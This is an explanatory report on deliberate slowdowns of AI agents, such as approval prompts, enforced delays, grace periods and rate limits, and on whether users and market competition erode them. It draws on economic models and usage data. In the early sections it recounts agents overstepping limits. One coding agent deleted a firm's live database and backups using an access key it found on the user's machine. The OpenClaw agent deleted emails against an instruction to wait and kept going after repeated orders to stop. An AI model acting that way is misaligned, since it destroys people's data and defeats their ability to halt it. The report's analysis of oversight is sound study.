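# Will deliberate slowdowns of AI agents survive users and competition?

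## What deliberate slowdowns are and who can remove them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to work through a task on its own. A deliberate slowdown is any feature that makes such an agent act later or less often than it could, so that a person can intervene. For example, a coding agent may ask permission before it deletes a file, or a web host may keep a deleted database for two days before destroying it. These features take time or attention, and in many current products somebody can turn them off. It is unclear whether they will last while they remain optional, or whether law or an industry norm would have to keep them in place.

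Deliberate slowdowns concern what a finished agent does and how soon. News coverage in 2026 also uses "slowdown" to mean slower development of more powerful models, as when Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, described an AI industry "begging for a slowdown". Either kind of slowdown can happen without the other. A company could stop training new models for a year while its existing agents kept deleting files unasked, or it could speed up training and ship agents that ask about everything.

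### Why a person cannot simply watch

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any software the model can call, such as a command that reads a file or a request that sends an email. The model picks a tool, the surrounding software (called the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Willison notes that OpenAI gave journalists a different definition, a system that can work independently on a user's behalf. His own is more useful here because it shows that a slowdown can go between the model choosing a tool and the harness running it.

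That gap is short. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper on an automatic checker for agents' actions, timed an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.75 seconds per step over 277 steps. A person following along would have to read and judge a command about every four seconds for the whole job, yet much of the appeal of an agent is that nobody has to watch it.

An agent can also do all the damage in a single step. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the firm's live database and its backups. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's own account, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, it sent one command to the web host Railway, and the deletion took nine seconds. Someone watching the screen would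 hardly have had time to read the command and react. Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's post on the host's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### Four kinds of slowdown

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up a mailbox. The agent has sorted the mail and is about to delete 400 messages, 30 of which the owner still needs. There are four ways to delay the deletion.

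A confirmation, or approval prompt, is a stop at which the agent waits until a person approves or rejects an action. A familiar example is the "Are you sure?" box that appears before a computer erases a disk. In the mailbox, the agent shows its list and does nothing until the owner answers. At three seconds a message, a proper check of 400 takes twenty minutes of the owner's attention, and an owner who skims the list will probably miss some of the thirty. Nobody can predict how long the agent will have to wait. If the owner has gone to bed, the job stops until morning.

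Designers therefore try to make agents ask less often. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes prompts before every consequential action, but also triggers that halt the agent only at signs of risk, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for supervising agents, the developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. Deleting mail on a website means clicking a button, so the second model would decide whether the agent asks before deleting the 400 messages.

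An enforced delay is a fixed wait before an action takes effect, whether or not anyone is watching. Gmail has one for outgoing mail. According to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*, users can set it to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds and retract a message during that time. In the mailbox example, the agent might announce the deletion and carry it out ten minutes later unless the owner objects. This takes time but no one's attention, and everyone knows the length of the wait beforehand. Thirty such steps, each dependent on the last, would add five hours to a job. The wait protects the mail only if the owner happens to look within ten minutes, whereas a confirmation step would block the deletion until the owner approved it.

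A grace period is a time during which a person can still cancel or undo an action already ordered. For example, Gmail users can recover a message from the trash folder for 30 days (Google, *Delete or recover Gmail messages*). The agent can delete the 400 messages without delay, and an owner who misses an invoice the next week can still recover it. However, someone has to store the data, and data that a user wants gone remains in the meantime. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read. And an agent told to clean up might well press the trash folder's "Empty Trash now" button.

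The same pause can be an enforced delay for one person and a grace period for another. Gmail's hold on outgoing mail delays the message by some seconds for the recipient, but it is a grace period for the sender, who has already pressed Send and can carry on working.

A rate limit is a cap on how many actions an agent may take in a given time, like a bank's daily limit on cash withdrawals. At ten deletions a minute, the mailbox job takes forty minutes, and an owner who notices after three minutes has lost thirty messages instead of 400. The limit also slows every job that goes right. Whether it helps depends on what it counts. PocketOS lost its database to one command, so a cap on commands per minute would have changed nothing. A cap on requests would also fail to protect the mailbox if the mail service accepted "delete these 400" as a single request.

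### Settings and permission modes

A slowdown can be opt-in (off until the user turns it on), opt-out (on until the user turns it off) or mandatory (impossible for the user to turn off). The default is the setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing. When Gmail's hold on outgoing mail launched as a regular feature, it was off by default for everyone who had not already used the experimental version, according to Google's *Undo Send for Gmail on the web* (2015). The shortest of the four lengths in Google's current instructions is five seconds, so a sender can shorten the hold but apparently cannot remove it. This suggests that optional slowdowns can become mandatory as well as disappear, though a five-second delay on an email is a very small burden.

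The most common deliberate slowdown in AI agents today is the permission mode of a coding agent, a setting that determines which actions the agent can take without the user's approval. Anthropic describes six such modes in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent.

| Mode | What goes ahead without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The user approves or rejects each action |
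| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user approves or rejects each action |
| Plan | Research towards a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits in the working folder | A second model lets the action through or blocks it |
| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user approved in advance | The software refuses it |
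| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder, still meet a prompt or a refusal |

New interactive sessions in Claude Code now start in auto mode, one of several changes to defaults that developers made in 2026. Confirmation of most actions has therefore gone from opt-out to opt-in. Under automated review, a second model checks actions instead of the user. This also takes time (the checker in *SAFETY SENTRY* needed 1.57 seconds per step), but nobody can use that time to step in, so it is not a deliberate slowdown in the sense above.

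These modes make little use of timed waits, though one prompt has a time limit. When an agent in auto or bypass mode tries to delete something like the user's home folder, the terminal shows a two-minute countdown, which any key press stops. If no one answers, Claude Code denies the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses without asking. The countdown is a deadline for confirming the deletion, whereas an enforced delay would let the deletion go ahead after two minutes.

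### Who can remove a slowdown

Users can remove slowdowns themselves with little effort. In Claude Code, one key combination cycles through the modes, and users can reach auto mode this way without a confirmation prompt. Some approval prompts also include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users can remove later stops while responding to one. Bypass mode takes more effort because users must enable it at launch and accept a warning, though the software remembers their acceptance. From version 2.1.311, users can also remove the prompt for dangerous deletions in bypass mode by setting a variable whose name contains the words "even more dangerously".

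The user's employer can override much of this, in either direction. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators disable auto mode and bypass mode for all staff, so the firm can decide whether confirmations are mandatory for its employees. Administrators can also make bypass mode the default. In organisations with the settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data, sessions start in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode, but employees can still switch.

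People who write shared instructions can also remove slowdowns, though they are less visible. Programmers download other people's projects, which can contain settings and plain-text guidance that the agent loads along with the code. Claude Code ignores a project file that tries to set auto or bypass mode. It accepts the other modes, and a project's setting overrides the user's own, so a stranger's file can switch a session from Manual to accept edits. Plain-text guidance is harder to police because any sentence that urges the agent to keep going may weaken a request to wait.

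The developer sets the default for everyone who never opens the settings. Anthropic also shows a one-time prompt to some users who had chosen another mode, asking them to change to auto. But it can also switch auto mode off from its own servers.

The PocketOS case shows that the service an agent acts on can also impose a delay. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but deletions sent by a program took effect at once. The agent sent its deletion this second way, using an access key it had found on the user's machine. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) records that the 48 hours now cover deletions by programs too. A grace period like this stays in place whatever permission mode the user picks. It can also protect people who had no say in the settings, such as the rental companies that had to reconstruct their bookings after the deletion.

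A slowdown can also disappear without anyone removing it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It archived or deleted hundreds of messages. She ordered it to stop, wording the order in different ways, but it continued until she ran to her computer and killed the processes (Tom's Hardware, *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*). In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue explains that the same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox, but the real one was too big for the model's working memory. When the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room, a step known as compaction, her instruction was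 lost. She was not certain that this was the full explanation. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, and thought she might have missed one (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

Anthropic warns that auto mode has the same weakness. The second model treats "wait until I review" as a reason to block an action, but it rereads that sentence from the conversation each time, and compaction can remove it. For a hard guarantee, the company recommends a written rule in the settings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends more generally that developers build the means of pausing and stopping an agent outside the model's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

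### Two pressures

Two forces could weaken the slowdowns that people are free to remove. The first is annoyance. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025), which studies pauses and questions in conversations with AI systems, defines "positive friction" as a deliberate slowing that has long-term benefits but that users may find intrusive or unwelcome. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of approval prompts from a coding agent. Some users then click "always allow". Others keep approving without reading, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue, which leaves the prompt in place but removes most of its benefit.

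The second force is competition. A developer whose agent stops to ask may fear losing customers to a rival whose agent finishes sooner, and may remove that step even if it prevents accidents. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer or user gives up by choosing the safer version. The fear alone could be enough to change a default, even if customers wouldn't actually leave over a few prompts.

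Most of the evidence on both pressures concerns confirmations in coding agents, which are widespread and leave records. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. They sorted the protections they found in products and in research into five categories, none of which is a timed delay. Findings about confirmations may not apply to delays, because a user who is tired of answering prompts is objecting to a demand on their attention, and a ten-minute wait makes no such demand. A wait may irritate users for other reasons, or hardly at all if they are away, but far fewer researchers have studied how users react to one.

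## Theory: the alignment tax and the incentives to drop a safeguard

Deliberate slowdowns annoy users by taking their time and attention, and can lose a firm sales to its competitors. The people who bear these losses may not be the ones who benefit. Research on the alignment tax deals with such losses, and economists have models of when a customer or firm will refuse to accept them. Both were developed for other problems, so they apply only partly to an agent that is deliberately slowed.

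### The alignment tax

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the term. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful project to build a very capable AI needs extra code and testing and can't always take the fastest route. He expected it to take at least 50% longer than a project that cuts every corner, or two years longer if that was less. One possible cause of delay he listed was having a person review every major event, since the process can then go no faster than that person. An approval prompt slows an agent in the same way.

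Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), used the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019. He meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and the most competent AI he could otherwise have. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* gives this as the earliest recorded use and notes that Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, extra computing and worse performance as well as money. Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax: making people willing to accept it, through persuasion or agreements, and reducing it through technical work. A law that requires confirmations would be an example of the first, and an agent that asks less often but at better moments an example of the second.

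In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. He takes most of his examples from his work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike measures it by the extra computing the aligned model needs at run time to catch up. If it has to produce two answers every time and pick the better one, the tax is 100%.
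- A development tax is the labour and expense of alignment. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a raw model and having one that is aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike thought that three would do by the time he wrote.

A one-minute wait before each action is closest to a performance tax, if speed counts as one of the abilities that customers care about, but it fits none of these categories neatly. It uses almost no computing, so the tax would be near zero by Leike's measure, and extra computing couldn't shorten the wait. Adding a timer or a prompt takes the developer little work. Time to deployment covers the months before release, whereas users would face the wait on every job they give the agent.

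Researchers hope to reduce an alignment tax without losing any of the alignment. OpenAI, for example, recovered most of what InstructGPT had lost on standard tests by mixing some of the original training data back in. This is harder with a deliberate slowdown because the delay is itself the safeguard. Cutting a one-minute hold to one second nearly eliminates the tax, but it also leaves the owner almost no time to object. Designers can still lower the tax without weakening individual holds by using fewer of them or placing them where nobody is waiting for the result.

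### What a wait adds to a job

The effect of a series of fixed waits depends on how long the job would have taken without them. In this table, every wait lasts one minute and each step depends on the one before it.

| Job without holds | Holds | Job with holds | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, 20 actions | All 20 actions | 30 minutes | 200% |
| 10 minutes, 20 actions | The 5 riskiest actions | 15 minutes | 50% |
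| 8 hours, unattended | 20 actions | 8 hours 20 minutes | About 4% |
| 75 seconds, 20 actions | All 20 actions | 21 minutes 15 seconds | 1,600% |

The last row uses the pace of 3.75 seconds per step that *SAFETY SENTRY* measured. As agents get faster, a fixed wait takes up a larger share of the job's total time, although the user loses the same number of minutes. A developer who advertises speed would presumably care more about the percentage than the minutes.

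During an overnight run, holds protect almost nothing unless an alert wakes the owner, even though they seem to cause little inconvenience. A single confirmation request could stop the job until morning. For unattended work, a long grace period may be better than either, because the job can finish and the owner can still reverse any damage the next day.

The tax can also be zero or negative. Leike reports that alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard tests, and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. On average, people even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Wiktionary quotes a 2023 paper in which Kornai and colleagues write of a "safety dividend" where others expect a tax.

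The dividend from a slowdown would be the repair work it avoids. Suppose a harmful action takes ten hours to put right. Twenty one-minute holds per job save as much time as they take if they prevent one such action in every 30 jobs. With five holds per job, one in 120 is enough. A hold prevents the action only if somebody notices it in time, so the agent must attempt harmful actions more often than this, possibly much more often, for the holds to break even. A slowdown that saved users time overall would need no law to protect it, at least if users knew about the saving.

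### When a user keeps a confirmation

The same comparison works for a single approval prompt. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, d the chance that the user catches a harmful action at the prompt, and H the user's own loss if the action goes ahead. Let v be the value of a minute of the user's time and t the number of minutes the prompt takes. On average the prompt saves the user p × d × H and costs v × t. A user who considers only their own interest keeps it if

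p × d × H > v × t

Other people may lose something too. If E is the external harm, the prompt is worth keeping for society as a whole if

p × d × (H + E) > v × t

Suppose an agent prompts the user to approve each action, and one action in 2,000 is harmful and would cost the user $1,000. The user catches 13.6% of harmful actions (this rate comes from an experiment, and the other figures are illustrative). Each prompt then prevents an average loss of about $0.07 but takes a minute of the user's time, worth $0.50, so the user switches the prompts off. If nobody else is affected, that is the right decision, and a rule requiring the prompts would waste about $0.43 each time.

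If the same harmful action also costs other people $9,000, as when a software firm's deleted database contains its customers' bookings, the total saving rises to $0.68, more than the $0.50 the prompt costs. The prompt is then worth keeping overall, but the user still switches it off because their own costs and savings haven't changed. With these figures, the prompt is worth keeping only if other people lose more than about $6,350, over six times the user's own loss.

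If one action in 100 is harmful, each prompt saves the user $1.36 on average and survives without any help. The break-even rate is about one in 270. An agent can get above that rate by asking only about the riskiest actions. Suppose one of 2,000 actions is harmful, and a filter selects the 100 riskiest, including the harmful one. The user answers 100 prompts instead of 2,000, so the cost falls from $1,000 to $50, while the expected saving stays at $136. The saving may rise, because someone who sees fewer prompts may read them more carefully. But real filters will sometimes miss the harmful action, and then nobody gets a chance to stop it.

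If users reason roughly like this, prompts for routine actions should disappear first, and prompts for rare, drastic ones should last. Claude Code's modes fit this pattern, since even bypass mode has a check on deleting the home folder. But Anthropic chose that check, so it is weak evidence about what users would keep.

The person using the agent may also not be the one who bears H. An employee who loses the company's database is embarrassed or perhaps fired, while the employer bears most of the loss. Each prompt takes the employee's attention, and the employee would drop many that the employer would want to keep. Companies can deal with this by locking the settings. Harm to people outside the company is harder to deal with because they can't change the settings and often don't know that the agent exists.

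*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar split for AI risks in general. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments and other rule-setters. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, in which those who could reduce a risk don't bear all of the resulting harm. The survey asked about broad categories such as cyberattacks and false information, so it provides little evidence about any particular prompt. Users are also among the groups judged most vulnerable, and those who expect to be harmed have a reason to be careful.

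### The developers' game

Users who would keep a slowdown can still lose it if the developer removes it or turns it off by default. In a simple example, two developers have similar agents, and each can keep its slowdown or drop it. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps | B drops |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 14 |
| A drops | A 14, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps its slowdown, A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops, A earns 8 by dropping and 5 by keeping. Whatever B does, A earns more by dropping, and the same is true for B, so dropping is the dominant strategy for both. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers earn 8, although both would have preferred the 10 they would earn if both kept their slowdowns, and neither can get back to 10 alone.

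If a developer who drops the slowdown faces an expected liability cost of 5, dropping earns 9 instead of 14 against a rival who keeps it, and 3 instead of 8 against a rival who drops it. Keeping still earns 10 and 5, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for any expected cost above 4, while below 3 dropping is still better in both cases. Between 3 and 4, dropping pays only if the rival keeps the slowdown, so the market would probably split into one cautious agent and one fast one. Because these are expected costs, the penalty has to be ten times as large if courts or regulators catch only one case in ten.

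*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a published race game between two companies that resembles the table. In every round, "Unsafe" beats "Safe" whatever the other company does. But when the race ends, after nine rounds on average, each company risks losing everything it has earned, and the risk depends on how often it chose Unsafe. In a laboratory race of this kind, players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)). A delayed loss that falls on the company itself seems realistic for agents, since a developer can remove prompts, go months without trouble, and then lose its reputation when an agent deletes a single database.

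### When firms underinvest in safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask why companies would spend too little on safety. They focus on the care that companies take in developing AI, but they also count performance lost to safety measures, such as a speed limit that makes self-driving cars safer.

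In most industries, they argue, companies are pushed to make safe products by customers who avoid dangerous ones, liability for harm, and regulation. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is, and the companies and regulators may not know either. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has less reason to worry about a disaster that would cost far more than that. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and companies can move to another country to avoid regulation.

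Competition makes this worse by raising the value of speed. If one company cuts its safety spending to get ahead, its rivals have a reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues consider why drug companies, which also gain from being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level that most people accept. This would suggest that a minimum standard for agents could coexist with strong competition on everything else.

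They also warn against treating every such race as harmful. In a price war, sellers would all be better off keeping prices high, but customers gain from the lower prices. Some competition over approval prompts is probably similar. If developers drop prompts that caught nothing, users save time and nobody is worse off. The two inequalities above distinguish these cases, since the race does damage only where a prompt's benefits, including the harm to third parties it prevented, outweighed its burden.

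### What would make keeping it pay

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation, here keeping the slowdown, more likely. Four correspond to entries in the payoff table. Companies are more likely to keep the slowdown if they gain more when both keep it (the 10s), lose less by keeping it alone (the 5), gain less by dropping it alone (the 14), and do worse when both drop it (the 8s). The fifth factor is trust, or how likely each company thinks the other is to keep its slowdown.

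With the numbers above, trust makes no difference, because a developer earns more by dropping its slowdown even when it is certain that its rival will keep its own. But if customers are slow to move, a company that drops alone might earn 9 instead of 14. If the rival keeps its slowdown with probability q, keeping then earns 10q + 5(1 − q) on average and dropping earns 9q + 8(1 − q), so keeping is better when q is above 3/4. Two developers can now both keep their slowdowns if they trust each other enough, but otherwise both will drop them. A public commitment or an industry norm might be enough to sustain the slowdowns in this case, whereas in the original game somebody would have to change the payoffs.

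Repetition also helps sustain slowdowns, because developers set their defaults again with every release and each can respond to what the other did. Suppose that once one developer drops its slowdown, the other does the same and neither restores it. Dropping first then earns 14 once and 8 in every later period, instead of 10 in every period. If a developer values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, keeping the slowdown is at least as good as dropping it when 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 8δ, or δ ≥ 2/3. A developer with patient investors could easily meet this condition, but one that expects the market to be decided within a year might not. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a game played once.

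This kind of restraint requires each company to see what the other does. Defaults are easy to check, because anyone can install a rival's agent and count the prompts. It is much harder to tell whether the rival's prompts appear at the right moments, or whether a model that replaced them catches as much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is too simple here. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, and they may break an agreement by accident, or without anyone being sure they have.

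### Race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing to that rival.

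Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is s × e × ε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n), or at full safety if that value is above 1.

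With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60% risk. Knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk for two teams at full enmity from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts its safety to stay ahead.

These percentages don't carry over to agent products, because the race between them has no finish line and a deleted mailbox isn't a disaster for everyone. The role of µ might carry over. It measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and teams take full precautions once µ is large enough. If customers choose an agent mainly for the quality of its model, a developer gains little by removing prompts, so it can keep them. But if the leading models are about equally good, customers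 may choose the agent that is smoother to use.

Two economic models from 2026 test the assumption that restraint is never in a company's interest, though they concern how fast companies develop AI rather than how fast their agents act. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both race. If it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both stable, and if it is high, only restraint is.

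Most accidents with agents do little harm to other developers. If a rival's agent deletes a customer's database, a developer loses nothing and might gain the customer. But an accident bad enough to bring strict regulation for everyone, or to put companies off agents altogether, would hurt all developers. Those who fear such an accident have a selfish reason to want their rivals to be careful, and perhaps to be careful themselves.

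Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what one careful company can achieve alone. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain, but each lab counts only its own share of the loss. Three racing labs finish the final stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures come from illustrative inputs, not estimates. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. A voluntary agreement on safety audits does not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

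Restraint by one company probably achieves more when the safeguard is an approval prompt. A developer that keeps its prompts protects its own customers, and anyone their agents might harm, whatever its rivals do. This protection shrinks only as customers leave, so the number who would leave matters for both the developer's profits and public safety.

### Where the premises may fail

The payoff of 14 for dropping alone assumes that the slowdown drives customers away. Leike finds this plausible for competitive markets, where he thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He adds that customers who use a model through an API (a connection from their own software) can switch suppliers especially easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, both of which became more widely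 used. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways, so the example proves little. An agent that a company has connected to its files, permissions and working habits may also be harder to replace than an API model.

Customers may also want caution. A bank that buys a coding agent for a thousand programmers probably cares more about avoiding deleted databases than about saving seconds per task. An agent without confirmations could be the inferior product for that bank. If so, a developer who alone drops them might earn less than 10, and the table would no longer describe a dilemma. The market could also split, with developers keeping confirmations in the versions they sell to companies and dropping them from the versions individuals use.

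An easy off switch may also weaken the competitive pressure. Users annoyed by a confirmation prompt can turn it off instead of switching to another product, so a developer loses few customers by leaving it on by default. If a slowdown is mandatory in one product, those users can only put up with it or leave. An opt-out prompt should therefore be easier for a single company to maintain than a mandatory one, but it doesn't protect anyone from users who turn it off. A mandatory prompt would be stable mainly if all competitors had one. This is an inference from the payoffs, and the models above don't cover it.

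The game also assumes that early gains last. Askell and colleagues say they analyse a pessimistic case, in which whoever comes first has at least a moderate advantage. But companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes, and some researchers think entering later is often better. Askell and colleagues also treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they don't believe this and other motives usually favour caution. Even a monopolist would have some reason to drop a slowdown that its users dislike, because a slower product is worth less to them.

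Instead of keeping or dropping user confirmation, many developers can replace it with automated review by a second model. If that model catches more harmful actions than a tired user does, the change can leave both the user and everyone else better off. The disappearance of the confirmation therefore doesn't, on its own, show that the market has failed. Whether it has failed depends on how many harmful actions get through afterwards and who bears the harm.

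Finally, customers can only reward safety that they can see. A user notices the interruption from a prompt on the first day, but its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, 78% of users will see no harmful actions in their first 500 prompts. Most of them could reasonably conclude that the prompts are useless, whether or not that is true for their work. Developers have a similar bias before a launch. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* observes that the danger of a faster rival getting there first is then more salient than the harm a precaution might prevent. Published accident rates for each agent and permission mode would help both groups, because no single user sees enough actions to estimate the risk.

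## Usage records and surveys: what users do with approval prompts

A developer can count how often its users approve prompts, refuse them or turn them off. Outsiders see these numbers only if the developer publishes them, as Claude Code's developer did in February and August 2026. Both sets of figures date from before auto mode became the default, so they show how people handled prompts they were free to turn off. Evidence about users' reasons comes from surveys and interviews, which cover far fewer people and rely on their descriptions of their own habits.

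### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. On the API, it sees individual actions by thousands of customers' agents but can't tell which actions belong to the same job. Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so a Claude model did much of the classifying.

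The approval figures cover people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as a sign that trust grew steadily, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit their preference for independence.

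Some of the increase may also reflect which users reached 750 sessions. The study appeared five months after the first of these users signed up, so anyone who had reached that number had averaged at least about five sessions a day. People who work that intensively may have disliked prompts from the first week. A curve of averages can't distinguish these users from people who changed their habits.

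Users can also stop the agent while it works. Anthropic measured the share of turns that users interrupted, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that users start by checking each action beforehand, so they rarely need to step in later, and with experience shift to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

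Anthropic also argues from this data that a policy requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product that such a rule would slow down, so its reading of the data needs checking against other evidence.

### Whether supervision changes form or shrinks

Many users say they watch their agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% reported watching the output and intervening when needed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary.

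Users mostly interrupt agents to correct the work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in the next largest (17%), they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% gave a misunderstood task as a reason for intervening, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such corrections are useful, but they are a poor substitute for a check on deletions.

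Interruptions also come later than a prompt would. They work only if the user notices in time, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The delay hardly matters when the user can undo the action, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions on its API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones.

People appear to be least involved in the most demanding tasks. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of API actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a steeper decline in separate records of Claude Code use. It rated supervision as low if the human was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Among the shortest 90% of turns, 9% had low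 supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%.

Part of that contrast comes from the length of the turns. Someone who types for one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute one, even if they watch the screen throughout. Jellyfish Research also can't tell whether a person was interrupting the agent or giving it more information. Its data show that people type little during long runs, but this is weaker evidence of a lack of supervision than it first seems.

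Wu and colleagues looked more directly at whether developers who give agents more freedom compensate by using more safeguards or reviewing the remaining prompts more closely. They compared autonomy in different kinds of work with the use of various safeguards and found no significant link in any of the 110 pairings. Greater autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of 77 pairings. Wu and colleagues leave open whether these developers compensate by watching the agent instead, and suggest that future studies test this.

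Anthropic's two rates are averages over all interactive sessions, so they don't show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. The company acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some users thus seem to replace approvals with interruptions, while others supervise less. Interrupting is better suited to steering a job than to preventing a sudden loss.

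### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex. Simon Willison, who has no product at stake, agrees in his comment on the post that "confirmation fatigue is real."

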